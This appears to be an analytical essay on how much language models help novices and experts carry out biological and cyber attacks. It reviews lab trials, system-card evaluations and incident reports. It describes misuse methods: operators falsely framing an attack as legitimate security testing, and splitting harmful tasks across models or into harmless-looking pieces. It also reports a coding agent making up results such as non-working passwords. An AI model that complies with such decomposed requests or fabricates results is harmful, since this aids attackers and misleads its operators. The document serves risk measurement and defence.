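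Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations from that task. Sixty people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began lab work with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, compared with 21% using the original count.

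The models often gave wrong advice on a question that required no practical skill, and the novices didn't know enough to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway. People who ended up with a good plan may also have been more able already, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest.

Skill at using models may also be a cause, but the evidence is mixed. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. What they asked may have mattered more than how often. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models answered poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, and made several important mistakes that the newer ones don't.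 If so, lack of skill with models is becoming less of a barrier, even for novices who don't improve.

### Which assumption fails

In the five-stage example, suppose the first three stages are planning and the last two are laboratory work. The person succeeds at each planning stage with probability 0.2 and at each laboratory stage with probability 0.9, while the model succeeds at each planning stage with probability 0.9. If the model does the planning and the person does the laboratory work, the pair finishes 59% of the time, 91 times as often as the person alone.

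A beginner is unlikely to be that good in a laboratory. If the probability at each of the last two stages is only 0.3, the pair finishes

0.9³ × 0.3² ≈ 6.6%

of the time, which is close to the 5.2% in the trial. But the person alone now finishes only 0.2³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.07% of the time, so the model still makes success 91 times as likely. Poor laboratory skills reduce both rates by the same factor, so they cancel out of the ratio.

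In the trial, the ratio was 0.79, and the upper end of its interval was 2.62. With three planning stages, even a ratio of 2.62 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.38 times at each stage (1.38³ ≈ 2.62), whereas the example assumed 4.5 times. The example was therefore wrong to assume that the model's advantage in planning reaches the person who has to use the plan.

The example fails for two reasons. People with only the internet planned much better than they do in the example, since five of them finished everything. The model's help also lost much of its value between planning and lab work. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, 29 of 60 people (48%) had a workable plan, and 41% of those carried it out. Both figures are 90% in the example.

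Lack of tacit skill could still explain the ratio if the stages aren't independent. Suppose the few people who do well in a laboratory are the same ones who can plan from the internet alone. Models would then mostly help people who would fail later anyway. The model group would get further through the steps, but no more people would reach the end, which is roughly what happened. There is weak evidence of such a link in the data, as people in the internet group with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, a practical task.

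If bad advice was the main problem, the better models of 2026 should already have raised completion rates. But if the same people succeed with or without help, better advice alone would change them much less.

### Trials with newer models

No laboratory trial of the same size has tested this yet, but developers have published several smaller studies in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic reported two in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

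In the first, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal mistakes, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In five runs without a person, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, so the biologists apparently added little.

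It is easy to read this as a modest improvement on a plan that still doesn't work. But suppose, for simplicity, that the 18 points are independent and equally difficult. A protocol would then have no fatal mistakes with probability

(1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.03% for Opus 4.6 and (1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7% for Mythos Preview.

The chance of a flawless protocol would have risen 27-fold, yet a study with twelve people per group would almost certainly have no successes either way. Anthropic says it would consider an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes notable. At 1.8, about 15% of protocols would have none. A threshold based on average mistakes is therefore useful because it can detect a dangerous trend long before anyone succeeds. Someone with a flawless protocol would still have to do the laboratory work.

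In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe. Outside experts judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases the model elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Experts in the field, by contrast, could consistently come up with largely feasible plans. The trial had no group without the model, so we can't tell how much the model contributed.

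Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with teams in June. Five teams of three non-experts reported moderate to high help at most stages of a hypothetical attack, but every plan had critical gaps. A separate exercise was about protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three experts in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the expert pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours.

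Anthropic considers this the strongest sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise. That seems a fair reading, but six pairs is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places a fifth of the time by chance, and even a real advantage for specialists could easily fail to show up with so few pairs. The 72.5 days is also an estimate, because no pair did the work without a model.

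Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 and reported the results in September. The two specialist pairs scored slightly better than the three generalist pairs, but the graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

The September card also reports that the specialists caught technical problems the model had missed, such as a conflict between two parts of a design. Users tended to catch the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it, and to carry them forward otherwise. The novices had the same problem in the laboratory in 2025, but with less difficult work. Unlike the novices, these pairs included someone who was good at using models, which makes them a better approximation of a well-prepared attacker.

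Expert ratings of the models changed less than one might expect from these results. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, the median rating from biology experts was 2 for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. No expert gave either model a 4. But the panels were small and opinions varied widely. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0.

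### Cyberattacks

An attacker working on a computer often learns within seconds that a step has failed and can have the model read the error and try again, whereas someone in a laboratory may wait days to find out. Cyberattacks also involve no laboratory work for a novice to get wrong. These differences suggest that models add more to cyberattacks than to attacks that require laboratory work, but there are few controlled studies of people attacking computers with and without a model.

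*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) found that AI agents made it easier for novices to start on security exercises by giving them an overview and a structure to follow. This was a case study without a randomised comparison, so it can't show how large the effect is.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a 2024 Microsoft report on Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit that had used language models to research satellite communications and radar, and to help write scripts. The models assisted people who already knew how to break into networks.

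In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The operators told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing, and split the work into pieces that each looked harmless. The model sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

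Uplift depends on what the attackers could have done without the model, not only on the share of the work it did. These operators were skilled and might have broken into the same organisations without a model, only more slowly. If people do 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run 5 to 10 times as many attacks, though the time spent checking the model's claims would reduce that number.

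The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a similar change in quantity in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

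A controlled trial could easily miss an increase of this kind. Suppose an attacker gets into one organisation in 100, with or without a model, but a model lets the attacker try 1,000 organisations a month instead of 100. A trial that gave each participant one target would find a ratio of 1, meaning no uplift, even though break-ins would rise from one a month to ten.

Incident reports have no comparison group, and they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. A developer can see how people use its own model but not what they do with an open model on their own computers, and a victim often can't tell whether a person or a program typed a command. Some of the reported rise in AI-assisted attacks may also reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Still, the incidents are good evidence that attackers find models worth using, which trials with volunteers can't establish.

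### Combining models that are safe alone

An attacker can also use more than one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that two models together can do harmful tasks that a developer testing each one alone would find it unable to do. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that complied with them. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless on its own and an easier part that is plainly harmful, so they gave the first part to the capable model and the second to the weak one. A person divided the task in some experiments, and the weak model did in others. On tasks that included writing malicious code and manipulative posts, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone.

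For example, suppose a capable model does the difficult part of a task with probability 0.9 but always refuses the harmful part. A weak model does the difficult part with probability 0.05 and the harmful part with probability 0.9. The capable model alone never completes the task, and the weak one completes it 4.5% of the time. Together they complete it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

Each developer could test its own model and correctly conclude that the model is safe. The capable model's developer can't solve the problem with better refusals, because the model never receives a harmful request. To prevent the misuse, the model would have to refuse innocent work as well, or infer what its answer is for. The operators in the November 2025 campaign exploited the same difficulty with a single model by splitting their work into harmless-looking pieces.

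Splitting up a task doesn't always work. Some tasks have no difficult part that looks innocent, and somebody has to put the pieces back together, which may require expertise the attacker lacks. The experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier. Today's open models can do more of the difficult work themselves, so attackers have less need to split it up, but this doesn't reduce the risk.

Zhang and colleagues let their novices use several models at once, which may be one reason they found so much uplift and the novices had so little trouble with safeguards. But no group was limited to a single model, so we can't tell how much access to several models contributed.

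### Studies that would settle the size of the effect

The most useful next study would repeat the laboratory trial with current models. METR (2026) published an account by one of that trial's senior authors, who proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for major biology benchmarks, and needed four people's full attention for over a year. The author considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four new leading models came out during the trial, but most costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly easy.

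The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. This is reasonable for a model that people use through the developer's service, but not for an open model, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A repeat of the 2025 trial would need a different main outcome. If 6.6% of people finish without a model, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than four times as many as in 2025. Counting completed steps would require fewer people, but faster progress towards the same failure could look like real uplift, so the researchers should report both the steps completed and the share of people who finish.

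A third group, given only the internet and a correct written plan for the harmless task, could help explain the result. If its members finished no more often than the ordinary internet group, laboratory skill would be the main obstacle, and better advice from models would change little. If they finished much more often, the models' mistakes in 2025 would explain most of the missing uplift. Separately, giving half of the model group several weeks of practice with models, instead of four hours, would show how much prompting skill matters.

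Experienced people may be the more important group to study. They can spot bad advice and already have the practical skills, so the five-stage example's assumptions fit them much better than they fit novices. Yet there seem to be no published trials of how much models help experts in the laboratory. METR's author expects such trials to be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. He or she still wants researchers to start piloting them now.

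Even a precise measurement of uplift would not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected other obstacles to remain, such as getting materials without attracting attention, and few people want to cause an outbreak.

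For cyberattacks, researchers could randomly assign security professionals and novices to work with or without models on test networks. Each participant should have many targets and several weeks, and the main outcome should be the number of break-ins per person. Some of the networks should follow ordinary good security practice, to check whether that still stops nearly all attacks when the attacker never gets tired.
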